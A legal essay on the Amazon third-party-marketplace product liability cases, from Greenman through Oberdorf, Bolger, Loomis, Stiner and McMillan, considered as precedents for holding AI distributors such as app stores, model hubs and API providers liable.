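# Oberdorf and Bolger: the Amazon marketplace cases as precedents for the liability of AI distributors

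## Seller liability before the Amazon cases

Two American appeals courts have held that Amazon can be liable when defective goods that other companies sold through its website injure people. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc* (2019), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Pennsylvania law to a case about a dog collar. *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), in the California Court of Appeal, concerned a laptop battery. The Third Circuit later vacated its ruling and the parties settled. *Bolger* remains law in California, but courts in several other states have ruled for Amazon. The two decisions are among the nearest precedents for the liability of AI distributors, businesses that pass on AI models or applications made by other companies. Both cases depended largely on the meaning of "seller" in a body of law that American courts built for physical goods.

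### Strict product liability

Strict product liability makes a defendant liable for injury caused by a defective product, without proof that the defendant was careless. The Fourth Circuit's *Erie Insurance Company v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2019) gives the elements as Maryland's courts state them for every kind of product claim: a defect, "attribution of defect to seller", and a causal link between the defect and the injury. A negligence claim also requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The plaintiff need not have bought the product, and the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Parties to a Products Liability Action* includes users and bystanders among those who can sue.

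Open Casebook's *Products Liability* sets out the three kinds of defect that lawyers distinguish. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a batch. A design defect is an unsafe design, so it affects every unit. A warning defect is a lack of adequate warnings or instructions, and a claim based on it is called failure to warn. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where the flawed item is nearly enough to prove the case. For designs and warnings, many courts ask whether a safer design or a better warning was reasonable. This is close to asking whether the defendant took reasonable care, and *Products Liability* suggests that "strict" may no longer be the best name for liability across all three kinds.

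Strict liability covers bodily injury and damage to property. In *Erie*, a headlamp's batteries apparently set a house on fire, and the insurer paid $313,166.57. The doctrine generally does not cover purely economic loss, such as the profit a business loses while a machine stands idle. The usual reason is that a buyer can bargain over how well a product will perform and enforce that bargain through contract and warranty law, whereas a person maimed by the product has typically made no bargain about injury. Courts were not entirely uniform on this. In *Cova v. Harley Davidson Motor Co* (1970), the Michigan Court of Appeals let the owners of a golf course recover such losses from a manufacturer in strict liability. Still, the rule leaves little room for strict liability claims over products whose failures mostly cost money.

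### From makers to retailers

The founding case is the Supreme Court of California's *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. About two years later, a piece of wood flew out of the lathe and struck him on the forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the maker. The maker objected that he had given notice of his claim too late under the statute on sales, but Justice Roger Traynor answered that such liability did not depend on a contract of sale. A maker that puts an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without checking it for defects, is strictly liable if a defect in it injures someone. Greenman had only to prove that he was hurt while using the tool as intended, by a defect in its design and manufacture that he was unaware of. Traynor wrote that the purpose was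 to place the cost of such injuries on makers rather than on people "powerless to protect themselves".

A year later, the Supreme Court of California extended its rule to retailers in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964). Chester Vandermark's new Ford pulled to the right on a freeway and hit a light post about six weeks after he bought it. The dealer's contract limited its obligations to replacing defective parts, and a jury had cleared the dealer of negligence. The court let that verdict stand but held that the dealer was subject to strict liability regardless of its contract.

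Traynor's reasons recur in nearly every later case. A retailer may be the only business in the chain of distribution (the businesses through which a product passes from its maker to the consumer) that an injured person can reach, so holding it liable helps ensure that the person is compensated. Liability also gives the retailer more reason to check the product or put pressure on the maker to make it safer. And the maker and retailer can spread the cost by dividing it between them in their dealings. The dealer in *Vandermark* sold the car in the ordinary way, but none of these reasons depends on the dealer having owned it first, a point that plaintiffs suing Amazon would emphasize.

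Economic writing on accidents makes the safety reason more precise with the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent a harm, or arrange its prevention, at the lowest cost. Sharkey, in *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods*, argues that Amazon is the cheapest cost avoider and that courts should use this test to decide cases that have no precedent. The argument depends on the facts about each business, because a middleman with no practical way to find or remove a dangerous product is not the cheapest cost avoider, even if it is rich.

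Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts stated the rule in general form in 1965. The Restatements are summaries of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, and they bind only where a court adopts them. Section 402A makes anyone who sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user liable for the resulting physical harm, if the seller is in the business of selling such products and the product reaches the user without substantial change. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the injured person. The section's official comment f applies the rule to makers, wholesalers, retailers, restaurants and a cinema owner who sells popcorn, but not to an ordinary person who makes a single sale. Pennsylvania adopted the section in 1966, Texas in 1967 and Maryland in 1976.

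### Where seller liability stopped

Courts at first read "sells" broadly. In *Francioni v. Gibsonia Truck Corp.* (1977), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company leasing out hauling equipment counted as a seller, because "the fact of marketing" mattered rather than the means. The court did not treat the lessor as a seller in *Nath v. National Equipment Leasing Corp.* (1981), where the lease was only a way of financing a purchase. A finance lessor supplies money but does not select the goods, control their manufacture or vouch for their quality.

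Both decisions fed into the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Musser v. Vilsmeier Auction Co., Inc* (1989), the precedent on which Amazon would lean hardest in *Oberdorf*. An auction company had sold off the stock of a farm machinery business in liquidation. Three days after the sale, a 21-year-old tractor ran over the buyer's son. To decide whether the auctioneer was a seller, the court considered four factors:

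1. whether the business may be the only member of the marketing chain from which the injured person can get redress;
2. whether strict liability would give it an incentive to safety;
3. whether it is better placed than the consumer to keep defective products out of circulation;
4. whether it can spread the cost of compensation by charging for it in its business.

The auctioneer won, in part because the owner of the goods could be sued. The catalogue listed more than ninety tractors from over a dozen makers, and the auctioneer had no continuing relationship with any maker that it could have used to make the tractors safer. The court accepted that an auctioneer could pass on the cost of liability but thought this too minor to decide the case, and it compared the auctioneer to a newspaper or a printer of handbills. It added that an auctioneer specializing in one manufacturer's products would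 in effect be a seller.

Justice Larsen, dissenting, applied the same four factors and found all of them satisfied. The factors list what matters, but a judge must still decide how much control, or how close a tie to the maker, is enough.

Ownership did not decide who counted as a seller in Pennsylvania either. In *Hoffman v. Loos & Dilworth* (1982), a lower appeal court held that a sales agent that merely passed on orders for linseed oil could be a seller, though it never owned or held the oil. In *Cafazzo v. Central Medical* (1995), the state's highest court refused to treat a hospital and a physician as sellers of a medical device, even if the patient paid a surcharge for it, because their business was medical care. Judges in *Oberdorf* later disagreed over whether *Cafazzo* had made seller status a separate requirement that a plaintiff must meet before a court considers the four factors.

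The Restatement (Third), of 1998, defined sellers and distributors more clearly. Under section 20, a business sells a product when it transfers ownership, and "otherwise distributes" one when it provides the product in some other commercial transaction, such as a lease. Comment g excludes businesses that facilitate distribution only indirectly, by assisting distributors or providing services to them. In *Amazon.com, Inc. v. McMillan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Texas gave auctioneers, advertising agencies, newspapers, internet providers and shipping companies as examples. However, a business does not have to charge for a product to count as its seller. Texas courts had long treated a company that gives away samples in the hope of later sales as a seller of those samples.

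These limits all concern the defendant's role. Another limit is that a product is traditionally a tangible object. *Definition of Terms and Scope of Colorado's Product Liability Law and Statute* excludes services, thoughts, ideas and expressive content from the category, yet courts applying Colorado law have held that aviation charts are products. The usual explanation is that pilots use a chart as an instrument, more like a compass than a book. Software shares some features with both instruments and books.

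Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online businesses a further defense. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court had let defamation claims proceed against a website host. The section forbids treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by another "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Courts have read the protection broadly, and it has defeated suits over chat rooms, classified advertisements and social networks. It fits a product claim less well, because the plaintiff is complaining about a product, such as a battery, and not about the page that advertised it. In *Erie* the Fourth Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling that Amazon was immune, reasoning that the Act protects publishers of other people's speech, not sellers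 of defective products. It is less clear whether Section 230 bars a failure-to-warn claim, since the missing warning might have been text in the listing.

### How a marketplace sale works

Amazon sells its own goods and also lets independent businesses, known as third-party vendors, offer theirs through its online marketplace. By 2019 there were more than a million of these vendors. The Third Circuit and the California Court of Appeal describe the steps of a sale in much the same way.

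A vendor accepts Amazon's standard contract, chooses a product, and supplies a description and pictures. The vendor sets the price, which may not exceed its price elsewhere. Amazon formats the listing, adds a "Sold by" line with the vendor's name, and may remove the listing at any time. The customer pays Amazon. Amazon keeps a commission, typically 7 to 15 percent of the price, plus a monthly or per-item fee. It sends the vendor the rest at least every two weeks.

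Some vendors ship the goods themselves, as the vendor of the collar in *Oberdorf* did. Others pay extra for Fulfilled by Amazon, a program in which Amazon stores the goods in its warehouse, packs them (sometimes in Amazon-branded packaging), ships them and handles returns. The vendor still keeps legal title until the customer buys the goods. All vendors may communicate with customers only through the means Amazon provides, and they must indemnify Amazon for losses from claims over their products.

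### The rulings before July 2019

Amazon kept winning cases with facts like these. In *McDonald v. LG Electronics* (2016), a defective-battery case discussed in Elvy's *E-Commerce Platforms as Product Merchants and Sellers*, a federal court in Maryland reasoned that Amazon had merely provided a "platform" for someone else's sale. In 2018, a federal judge in New York wrote in *Eberhart v. Amazon* of "an emerging consensus" that Amazon was not a seller. Courts applying the laws of New Jersey, Illinois, California and Ohio reached the same result. When the Third Circuit ruled in July 2019, Judge Anthony Scirica observed in dissent that every court to consider the question so far had sided with Amazon.

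The courts used different tests. In *Erie*, the Fourth Circuit based its decision on title. The headlamp had sat in Amazon's warehouse, but the vendor still owned it, so the vendor was the seller. Amazon's services did not make it a seller, just as delivering the package did not make UPS one. In *Fox v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2019), the Sixth Circuit rejected that approach because Tennessee's statute counts lessors as sellers, and a lessor need not transfer title. It asked instead whether Amazon had exercised sufficient control over the product, a hoverboard whose battery had burned down a family's house. Amazon won under that test too, because it had not chosen the hoverboard, set its price or made claims about its safety.

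In *Fox*, Amazon had identified at least 17 complaints of fires or explosions in the United States by the time it stopped all hoverboard sales in December 2015. It also knew that about 250,000 hoverboards had been sold on its marketplace in the previous 30 days. It sent buyers an email that mentioned "safety issues" but did not mention fire or the halt in sales. The Sixth Circuit let the family pursue a negligence claim over that warning, because such a claim did not depend on whether Amazon was a seller.

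Amazon's victories were weaker authority than their number suggests, because most came from federal courts, which must predict how a state's own judges would rule and are wary of innovating. Judge Diana Motz, who joined the result in *Erie*, noted that Amazon had moved nearly every such case into federal court, and thought this had arguably stunted the growth of state law. The older rules, she wrote, were based on a supply chain in which each company took title to the goods, and Amazon's lack of title was "surely no accident". Maryland's courts or legislature remained free to decide differently. She also pointed to *Apple v. Pepper*, in which the US Supreme Court had just held that people who buy other developers' apps from Apple's store are, for antitrust purposes, buying directly from Apple.

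An app store is an online shop where one company offers apps from many developers. A model hub is a website where developers upload model weights for others to download. Weights are the learned numbers that software uses to run an AI model. An API provider runs its own or another developer's model on its own computers and lets customers' software query it through an application programming interface. When someone else made the app or model, each of these distributors can argue that the developer is responsible for an injury, as Amazon argued about its third-party sellers. Whether that defense succeeds depends on whether the law counts the distributor as a seller. For apps and models, it also depends on whether they are products at all.

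## The Oberdorf and Bolger decisions, 2019 to 2020

### The dog collar

On December 2, 2014, Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar on Amazon's website from a third-party vendor called The Furry Gang, which shipped it to her from Nevada. Amazon never owned or handled the collar. On January 12, 2015, she was walking her dog on a retractable leash when the dog lunged and the collar's D-ring broke. The leash sprang back into her glasses and left her permanently blind in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon's private investigator could find The Furry Gang afterwards.

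Oberdorf sued Amazon for negligence and strict liability, arguing that the collar had a defective design and lacked adequate warnings. A federal trial judge ruled for Amazon without a trial, finding that Amazon was not a seller under Pennsylvania law and that Section 230 barred her claims. On July 3, 2019, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit overturned most of that ruling. Judge Roth wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Shwartz joined. Judge Scirica dissented on seller status.

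Roth found that all four *Musser* factors favored liability. Amazon argued that an injured customer can sue the vendor, just as the plaintiff in *Musser* could sue the tractor's owner. Roth answered that vendors can hide from the people they injure, because all their contact with customers goes through Amazon. An Amazon vice president had admitted that the company generally took no precautions to ensure that vendors were in good legal standing in their home countries. Amazon also did not check whether vendors could be reached by a lawsuit. Roth concluded that this factor, the availability of another defendant, favored liability because Amazon enabled vendors to conceal themselves, not merely because the vendor in this case could not be found.

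On the incentive to safety, she relied on the powers Amazon had reserved in its contract. At its sole discretion, it could remove any listing, withhold payments, limit a vendor's transactions and end its services. Amazon could not redesign a collar, but it could stop offering a dangerous one, and liability would give it a reason to do so. It was also better placed than a customer to keep defective goods out of circulation. It had continuing relationships with vendors because of the prospect of further sales, and it could collect reports of defects more easily than the vendors could.

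Amazon could spread the cost of injuries because vendors had already agreed to indemnify it and it could charge riskier vendors a higher commission. The indemnity is the weaker argument, since it is worth little when the vendor has disappeared, as The Furry Gang had. A higher commission works better because Amazon collects it before anyone is hurt.

Amazon mainly argued that a seller must own or at least possess the product. Roth answered with the linseed oil case, *Hoffman v. Loos & Dilworth, Inc* (Wickersham, 1982). Jules Hoffman had used rags to apply the oil to his kitchen floor, and his family alleged that the rags ignited by themselves and started the fire that killed him. E.W. Kaufmann Company, the sales agent that passed on the order, earned a commission of a fifth of a cent per pound. The trial judge released Kaufmann from the case as a party to "a paper transaction". The appeal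 court reversed because Kaufmann was in the business of marketing merchandise, so its role was not "tangential". It sent the case back without finding Kaufmann liable.

Roth reasoned that Amazon did everything Kaufmann had done and more, since it also restricted vendors' prices, customer service and communications. Amazon objected that a sales agent typically represents a single company. She called this "a distinction without a difference", because Pennsylvania courts had treated large retailers with many suppliers as sellers. But Kaufmann, unlike Amazon, was a regular dealer in the product. According to its own affidavit, it took title to the manufacturer's oil and resold it, except in sales to this one packager, whereas Amazon never takes title to its vendors' goods.

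### Judge Scirica's dissent

Scirica thought the majority was wrong to start with the four factors. On his reading of *Cafazzo*, a court must first decide whether the defendant supplied the product. The court should use the factors only if it did, to help decide whether the supplier should be liable. Roth replied that Amazon was a seller even if Pennsylvania law required this first step.

Scirica wrote that in nearly all the Pennsylvania cases, the seller had transferred ownership or some other right to possess the product. These sellers included shops, equipment lessors and a pest control company that supplied insecticide as part of its service. He treated *Hoffman* as an exception for manufacturers' representatives, who promote a manufacturer's product and plan sales with the manufacturer, often with exclusive rights to a territory. Amazon, he wrote, was "not an outsourced sales force".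 Roth pointed out that nothing in *Hoffman* made Kaufmann's role exclusive. Scirica conceded that the *Hoffman* court had not discussed exclusivity, but he did not think Amazon resembled a sales agent, exclusive or not.

He found the auctioneer in *Musser* a much closer match. Both businesses provide a market for goods that other people own and have chosen to sell, and both serve many sellers on much the same terms. He put shopping malls, credit card companies and classified advertising websites in the same group. Each helps sales happen, but he did not believe that a Pennsylvania court would hold any of them strictly liable.

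Scirica would have ruled for Amazon on the four factors as well. The court in *Musser* considered whether another party was legally responsible, not whether it could pay, and the owner of an auctioned tractor may disappear or go bankrupt just as an Amazon vendor may. Amazon did not vet its vendors' products. It could start, as could any auctioneer, but Scirica did not think the law required a company to adopt "a fundamentally new business model simply because it could". Screening would also shut out some small businesses and reduce customers' choice. Only the ability to spread costs counted against Amazon, and he gave that little weight because many businesses only peripherally involved in a sale could also act as insurers.

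Roth replied that Pennsylvania law does not protect a company from liability just because its business model neglects safety. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to design businesses that do nothing to protect consumers. The two opinions differ mainly in that Scirica judged Amazon by the control it exercised over products, while Roth judged it by the control it had reserved for itself. *Musser* gives Scirica some support, because the court there assessed the auctioneer's business as it existed. But that auctioneer had no continuing control over the people whose goods it sold, whereas Amazon did.

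The judges also disagreed about how a federal court should predict state law. No Pennsylvania court had ruled on an online marketplace. Scirica thought a federal court in this position must take special care not to join an effort to change the law, and he gave weight to rulings for Amazon elsewhere. He also expected Pennsylvania's highest court to find section 20 of the Restatement (Third) helpful, since its treatment of businesses that merely facilitate sales matched the state's cases. Roth set the other courts' rulings aside because they depended on different statutes or on ownership rules that Pennsylvania did not share.

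### Section 230 and the limit to physical products

All three judges agreed that Section 230 barred only some of Oberdorf's claims. They asked whether the duty Amazon had allegedly breached came from its role as a publisher. Taking payments, relaying orders and collecting fees went beyond editing a website, so Oberdorf could pursue her claims about selling, inspecting, marketing, distributing, testing and designing the collar. Section 230 barred her failure-to-warn claims because she argued that Amazon should have added warnings to the vendor's listing, and deciding what to add to a page is a publisher's job.

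This reasoning does not cover warnings that would appear outside a web page, such as on a label or in a leaflet. Amazon never touched Oberdorf's package, so the listing was the obvious place for it to warn her. The reasoning would be harder to apply to a company that packs the goods itself.

In footnote 11, the majority limited its decision to Amazon's "role in effectuating sales of physical products offered by third-party vendors" and expressed no view on other companies' online marketplaces. *Oberdorf* therefore would not have decided whether an app store is a seller or whether software is a product, even if it had remained in force.

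### Vacatur, certification and settlement

On August 23, 2019, seven weeks after the panel's ruling, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case en banc, meaning before the full court. The Third Circuit's *Order Sur Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2019) vacated the panel's opinion and judgment. The order contained no criticism of the panel. Under the Third Circuit's *Internal Operating Procedures* (2018), the chief judge vacates a panel's opinion, in full or in part, whenever the court grants rehearing en banc. The vote therefore showed that the judges thought the case important enough to hear again, but not which side they favored.

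The full court heard argument in February 2020 and found that it could not predict how Pennsylvania's highest court would rule. On June 2, it sent the question to that court through a procedure called certification. It asked whether Pennsylvania law makes Amazon, or a similar online business, strictly liable when a third-party vendor uses its platform to sell a defective product that the business never owned or held (Smith, 2020, *Certification of Question of Law*).

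Smith, the chief judge, wrote that Pennsylvania's precedents could support either Roth's single test or Scirica's two steps. A rule that sellers must transfer ownership or possession would fit almost every past case, with *Hoffman* as a "prominent, although unsettled, exception". But a rigid rule seemed inconsistent with the state's habit of looking closely at the facts and disregarding artificial distinctions. Smith suggested that the test might be whether the defendant's role was too tangential, but admitted that the court did not know how much weight this idea carried.

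The parties settled before Pennsylvania's highest court answered the question. The appeal ended on September 23, 2020, according to the docket on PacerMonitor's *Heather Oberdorf, et al v. Amazon.com Inc* page. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Seller Liability Issue Dropped at Pennsylvania High Court* (2020) reported that the state court had marked the case as discontinued at the parties' request.

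A precedential panel opinion binds later panels of the Third Circuit, but it no longer binds anyone once it is vacated. In a partial dissent from a Ninth Circuit order in *ALDF v Veneman*, Thomas (2007) quoted the rule the Third Circuit had stated in 1973 that the legal status of a vacated order is "the same as if the order never existed". Thomas believed that a vacated opinion loses even its persuasive value.

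Some judges have relied on *Oberdorf* even after it was vacated. On August 26, 2019, three days after the vacatur, a federal court in New Jersey held that Amazon was a seller of a hoverboard that had injured a child. It was the first court to follow *Oberdorf*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Could Be Liable for Injury From Hoverboard* (2019). Amazon swiftly challenged the ruling, and Wichert's *Amazon Challenges Seller Liability Ruling Amid 3rd Circ. Case* (2019) noted that the ruling relied on a vacated opinion. In 2022, a judge in the same district also ruled against Amazon. That ruling, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Court Agrees With Insurer* (2022), repeats word for word Roth's sentence dismissing other states' statutes. A lawyer can still borrow the reasoning in *Oberdorf*, but cannot cite it as settling Pennsylvania law. The same applies to its ruling on Section 230, because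 the order vacated the whole opinion.

### The laptop battery

In August 2016, Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon for $12.30. The listing named the seller as "E-Life", a name used by Lenoge Technology (HK) Ltd., which took part in Fulfilled by Amazon. The battery came from an Amazon warehouse in Oakland, California, in an Amazon box sealed with Amazon tape. Amazon's fee was $4.87, about 40 percent of the price. Bolger dealt only with Amazon and believed that it had sold her the battery.

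The next month, Amazon suspended Lenoge over safety reports about its laptop batteries, and three weeks later it blocked the company permanently. Less than a month later, by Bolger's account, the battery exploded while she was using her laptop. She suffered serious burns and spent two weeks in hospital. Amazon had received no earlier safety report about that exact model. It removed the listing soon after she sued in January 2017, and three months later it emailed her advice to stop using the battery.

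Bolger also sued the companies that she believed had made or supplied it. Lenoge and another company, Herocell, did not respond. A third was in China, where formally delivering the complaint could take two to three years. The trial judge accepted Amazon's argument that it had only provided services and ruled in its favor without a trial. On August 13, 2020, the California Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that ruling on strict liability.

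Justice Guerrero's opinion asked whether Amazon was, in the words of *Vandermark*, "an integral part of the overall producing and marketing enterprise", rather than trying to fit it into a definition of "seller". Amazon had attracted Bolger to its website, set the format of the listing, taken her order and money, and stored and shipped the battery. Lenoge did not approve the sale and might not have known about it until Amazon sent a report. The opinion called Amazon's role "pivotal", whether Amazon was described as a retailer, a distributor or a facilitator.

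Two older California cases made this easier. In *Canifax v. Hercules Powder Co.* (1965), the court applied strict liability to a company that had passed on an order for a dynamite fuse and handled the billing but never possessed the fuse. *Barth v. B.F. Goodrich Tire Co.* (1968) concerned a dealer that supplied tires from its stock to fill another company's sale. The court held that strict liability required neither a sale nor a transfer of title.

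A link in the chain of distribution can still escape strict liability in California if the policies behind the doctrine do not apply to it. Guerrero found that all three of them applied to Amazon:

- **Compensation.** Amazon makes it possible for companies with little presence in the United States to sell to customers there. When their goods injure someone, Amazon may be the only business within reach, as Bolger's trouble with her other defendants showed.
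- **Safety.** Amazon tracked complaints and could suspend products or vendors. It had recently begun to require new sellers of replacement batteries to provide certification from Underwriters Laboratories, a product testing organization. Amazon also encouraged customers to expect safe goods.
- **Sharing the cost.** Besides its right to indemnity, Amazon required larger vendors to carry liability insurance. It could also withhold vendors' payments and change its fees.

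Amazon objected that it had not chosen to offer this battery, a point that had helped it win in *Fox*. Guerrero answered that Amazon had accepted Lenoge into its program, stored the battery and shipped it, which was enough to make it part of the chain of distribution. More fundamentally, she reasoned, Amazon had designed the system that allowed the sale, and different decisions would have produced a different mix of products. This second argument applies more broadly than the first, which depends on what Amazon did with this particular battery, because any company that runs an open marketplace has chosen its rules.

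Guerrero also rejected the comparison with auctioneers. The California cases apparently concerned used goods and auctioneers with no continuing link to the original suppliers, whereas Lenoge had been selling on Amazon for about four years. She spent less time on malls, card issuers and newspapers, writing that the "obvious differences" between them and Amazon did not need explaining. An explanation would have been useful, because it would have shown which parts of Amazon's role a business can lack and still be strictly liable.

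### Who would pay, and what the court left open

Amazon also argued that strict liability would act as a tax on "millions of faultless third-party sellers" and raise prices for customers. Guerrero replied that a plaintiff must still prove a defect, so liability would not make Amazon a general insurer. The policy was to share costs among businesses that handle the same product, and Amazon could seek payment from the vendor responsible. If that vendor could not pay, Guerrero reasoned, the loss should fall on a company that had profited from the sale rather than on the injured person. Amazon could absorb the loss, raise its fees on high-risk products or stop selling them.

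Nothing in the record showed that Amazon would have to raise everyone's fees, or that customers would end up paying. That is a sound answer to Amazon's evidence, but it does not settle the economic objection, because a higher fee on all replacement batteries would still fall on careful sellers unless Amazon could tell them apart from careless ones.

Two groups supporting Bolger argued instead that immunity would distort the market by giving Amazon an unfair advantage over traditional retailers, which would have to copy its model or lose customers to it (Selbin, Siminou and Ballan, 2020, *Application to File Amicus Curiae Brief*). This was advocacy for one side, and the California Court of Appeal did not rest its decision on this argument.

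Section 230 did not protect Amazon from liability either, because Bolger's strict liability claims concerned Amazon's role in distributing the battery and did not depend on whether Lenoge's listing was false or misleading. Guerrero distinguished *Gentry v. eBay Inc.* (2002), in which buyers of allegedly fake sports memorabilia had tried to hold eBay responsible for sellers' descriptions. She did not separately consider a claim that Amazon should have added a warning to the listing.

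The court limited its decision to Bolger's battery and expressed no opinion on other websites, or even on other sales through Amazon. It also did not decide whether the battery was defective. It reversed the summary judgment on strict liability, so Bolger could continue with those claims and try to prove a defect, but it left Amazon's victory on her negligence and warranty claims in place.

### The two decisions compared

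*Oberdorf* went further on the facts, because Amazon never possessed the collar. In *Bolger*, it stored, packed and shipped the battery, much as an ordinary retailer might. Guerrero relied repeatedly on that possession, although *Canifax* suggests that California law does not require it. Another California court considered directly whether possession was necessary in *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (2021).

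The legal tests overlap on compensation, safety and the sharing of costs. But the word "sells" in Section 402A gave Scirica a textual basis for requiring a transfer of ownership or possession, whereas California's courts felt free to depart from the Restatements, so Guerrero could treat the definition of a seller as a technicality. Judges have less room to do that in states where a statute defines the word.

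Both courts allowed claims about Amazon's own part in a sale to proceed despite Section 230. Only the Third Circuit ruled on failure-to-warn claims, and it held that Section 230 barred them.

The two decisions now differ greatly in authority. *Oberdorf* binds no court, and the question it tried to answer was left for Pennsylvania to resolve. *Bolger* is a published decision that California's trial courts must follow, but by its own terms it covers only one battery that passed through Amazon's warehouse.

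## How later courts treated marketplaces, app stores and AI applications, 2020 to 2026

### California extends Bolger

In *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (2021), the California Court of Appeal refused to limit *Bolger* to goods that pass through an Amazon warehouse, even though Amazon had stored and shipped Angela Bolger's battery.

Kisha Loomis paid $370 for a hoverboard in November 2015. The vendor traded as TurnUpUp and was allegedly based in China. Another company, Forrinx, which never appeared in court, shipped the hoverboard. Amazon never held it but earned a $55.50 fee. On December 10, after reports of fires, Amazon decided to remove every third-party hoverboard listing. Loomis's hoverboard arrived six days later. On New Year's Eve her son plugged it in to charge in her bedroom, and the hoverboard and her bed caught fire. She burned a hand and a foot fighting the fire.

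Judge Ohta, who wrote the opinion, gave two grounds for letting the plaintiff's strict liability claim proceed. The first was that Amazon was a direct link in the chain of distribution, as in *Bolger*. Ohta explained why Amazon differs from a shopping mall, which Guerrero had not done in *Bolger*. A mall owner charges rent and does not usually carry payments and messages between a shop and its customers, whereas Amazon carries both and takes a percentage of each sale.

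The second ground was a test that California courts use for businesses outside the direct chain of distribution. It requires that the defendant profited directly from the product, that its role was necessary in bringing the product to consumers, and that it could substantially influence how others made or distributed the product. Amazon argued that the market for hoverboards existed without it. Ohta answered that the relevant market was for TurnUpUp's hoverboards, and that Amazon had offered no evidence that it played no part in creating that market. Amazon had earned $110,645.92 from those hoverboards in three months, and it could demand safety certification before listing a product.

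*Loomis* adds nothing on Section 230, because Amazon accepted that the remaining claims concerned its role in the sale rather than the content of its website.

Justice Wiley agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain it in terms of accident costs. In his view, the purpose of tort law is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so courts impose duties on those who can prevent accidents cheaply and effectively. He illustrated this with a dozen California cases. Employers owed a duty to relatives who breathed asbestos dust from workers' clothes, because changing rooms and laundries were practical precautions. A valve maker owed no duty over asbestos gaskets made by other companies, because if every firm had to warn about every other firm's products, nobody would heed the warnings. A dealer in used machinery was not strictly liable, because he would have had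 to dismantle each machine to find its hidden flaws.

Wiley thought Amazon's was an easy case, and he took most of his evidence from Amazon's own publicity. The company had written that it blocked more than three billion suspect listings in 2018 and could trace and notify everyone who had bought a particular product. These claims show that precautions are possible, but not what further precautions would cost or how many injuries they would prevent. Wiley's reasoning supports negligence liability as well as strict liability, and several of his examples were negligence cases. Under strict liability, however, a plaintiff does not have to identify the precaution Amazon should have taken. Wiley expected the threat of paying for accidents to make Amazon look for it.

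### Ohio and Texas

The Supreme Court of Ohio had already ruled for Amazon in October 2020. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Not Liable for Defective Products Under Ohio Law* (2020) described the decision as the first by any state's top court on Amazon's liability for third-party products. Logan Stiner, 18, died after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought on Amazon from Tenkoris, a vendor that packed and shipped the powder itself. His father could not serve the Chinese manufacturer with the lawsuit, and after he dropped his claims against the other defendants, only Amazon remained.

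Ohio's product liability statute covers a "supplier", which it defines as a business that "sells, distributes, leases, prepares, blends, packages, labels, or otherwise participates in" placing a product in the stream of commerce. In *Stiner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, French (2020) read the last phrase more narrowly than its wording might suggest, because courts take a general phrase at the end of a list to cover only things similar to the items before it. Every activity on this list involves some control over the product. Amazon controlled its website and its dealings with Tenkoris, but French did not think this amounted to control over the powder. She declined to rely on the policies behind Section 402A because the legislature had expressly abolished Ohio's judge-made product liability claims in 2005.

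Justice Donnelly agreed with the result "reluctantly". He pointed out that the statute covers a business that merely puts a label on a product but not one that runs nearly every other part of the sale. He blamed the statute's age, as it took effect in 1988, before online retail. He also noted that the court had left open whether Amazon is a supplier when it fulfills the order itself. Amazon could plausibly qualify in that case, because the statute lists "packages" among the covered activities and Amazon packs the goods in Fulfilled by Amazon.

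In the Texas case, Morgan McMillan's husband bought a remote control that Amazon stored and shipped for a vendor with an address in China. Their 19-month-old daughter swallowed its battery, which permanently damaged her esophagus. The vendor never responded to the lawsuit. Texas's 1993 statute defines a seller as a business engaged in "distributing or otherwise placing" a product in the stream of commerce for a commercial purpose.

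In *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan* (2021), Justice Busby interpreted those words in light of the state's earlier cases and concluded that when a consumer buys a product in an ordinary sale, only businesses that gave up title to it somewhere along the chain can be sellers. "Otherwise placing" covers other transactions, such as leases and free samples. Amazon never held title to the remote, so it was not a seller, despite its control over the sale and delivery. Holding title does not always make a business a seller, either. In an earlier Texas case, the court had refused to treat an auctioneer as a seller even though it held title to the car, because it did not normally take title to the vehicles it auctioned. Four days after Busby's opinion, the Fifth Circuit applied this interpretation in *McMillan v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2021) and reversed the trial judge, who had ruled against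 Amazon.

Texas law generally protects sellers that did not make the product, but one exception applies when the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. McMillan relied on that exception, but under Busby's definition she could not use it against Amazon, even if the vendor was beyond the court's reach.

These statutes explain much of the split between the states. California's courts can extend strict liability when its purposes apply, and Ohta saw no need to follow rulings under other states' law because California's own courts had analyzed the doctrine so extensively. French and Busby had to interpret definitions written by their legislatures. But neither definition mentions title, and both end with a broad phrase that the judges chose to read narrowly. Amazon's handling of a product could also change the outcome in Ohio, where control matters, but not in Texas, where liability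 depends on title.

### Is title a good test?

Janger and Twerski (2023), in *Functional Tort Principles for Internet Platforms*, criticize courts for treating the word "seller" in Section 402A as if it were part of a statute. The section's purpose was to let injured customers recover from any business in the chain of distribution, and a company can avoid a rule based on who holds title by changing its contracts. In their view, Amazon has revived a form of privity, the old doctrine that a person could sue only the business they had a contract with. They would have courts look at how much control a platform has over the transaction, as courts do when they hold employers responsible for their employees. They argue that Amazon can insure against liability, in answer to the objection that it would make online marketplaces impractical.

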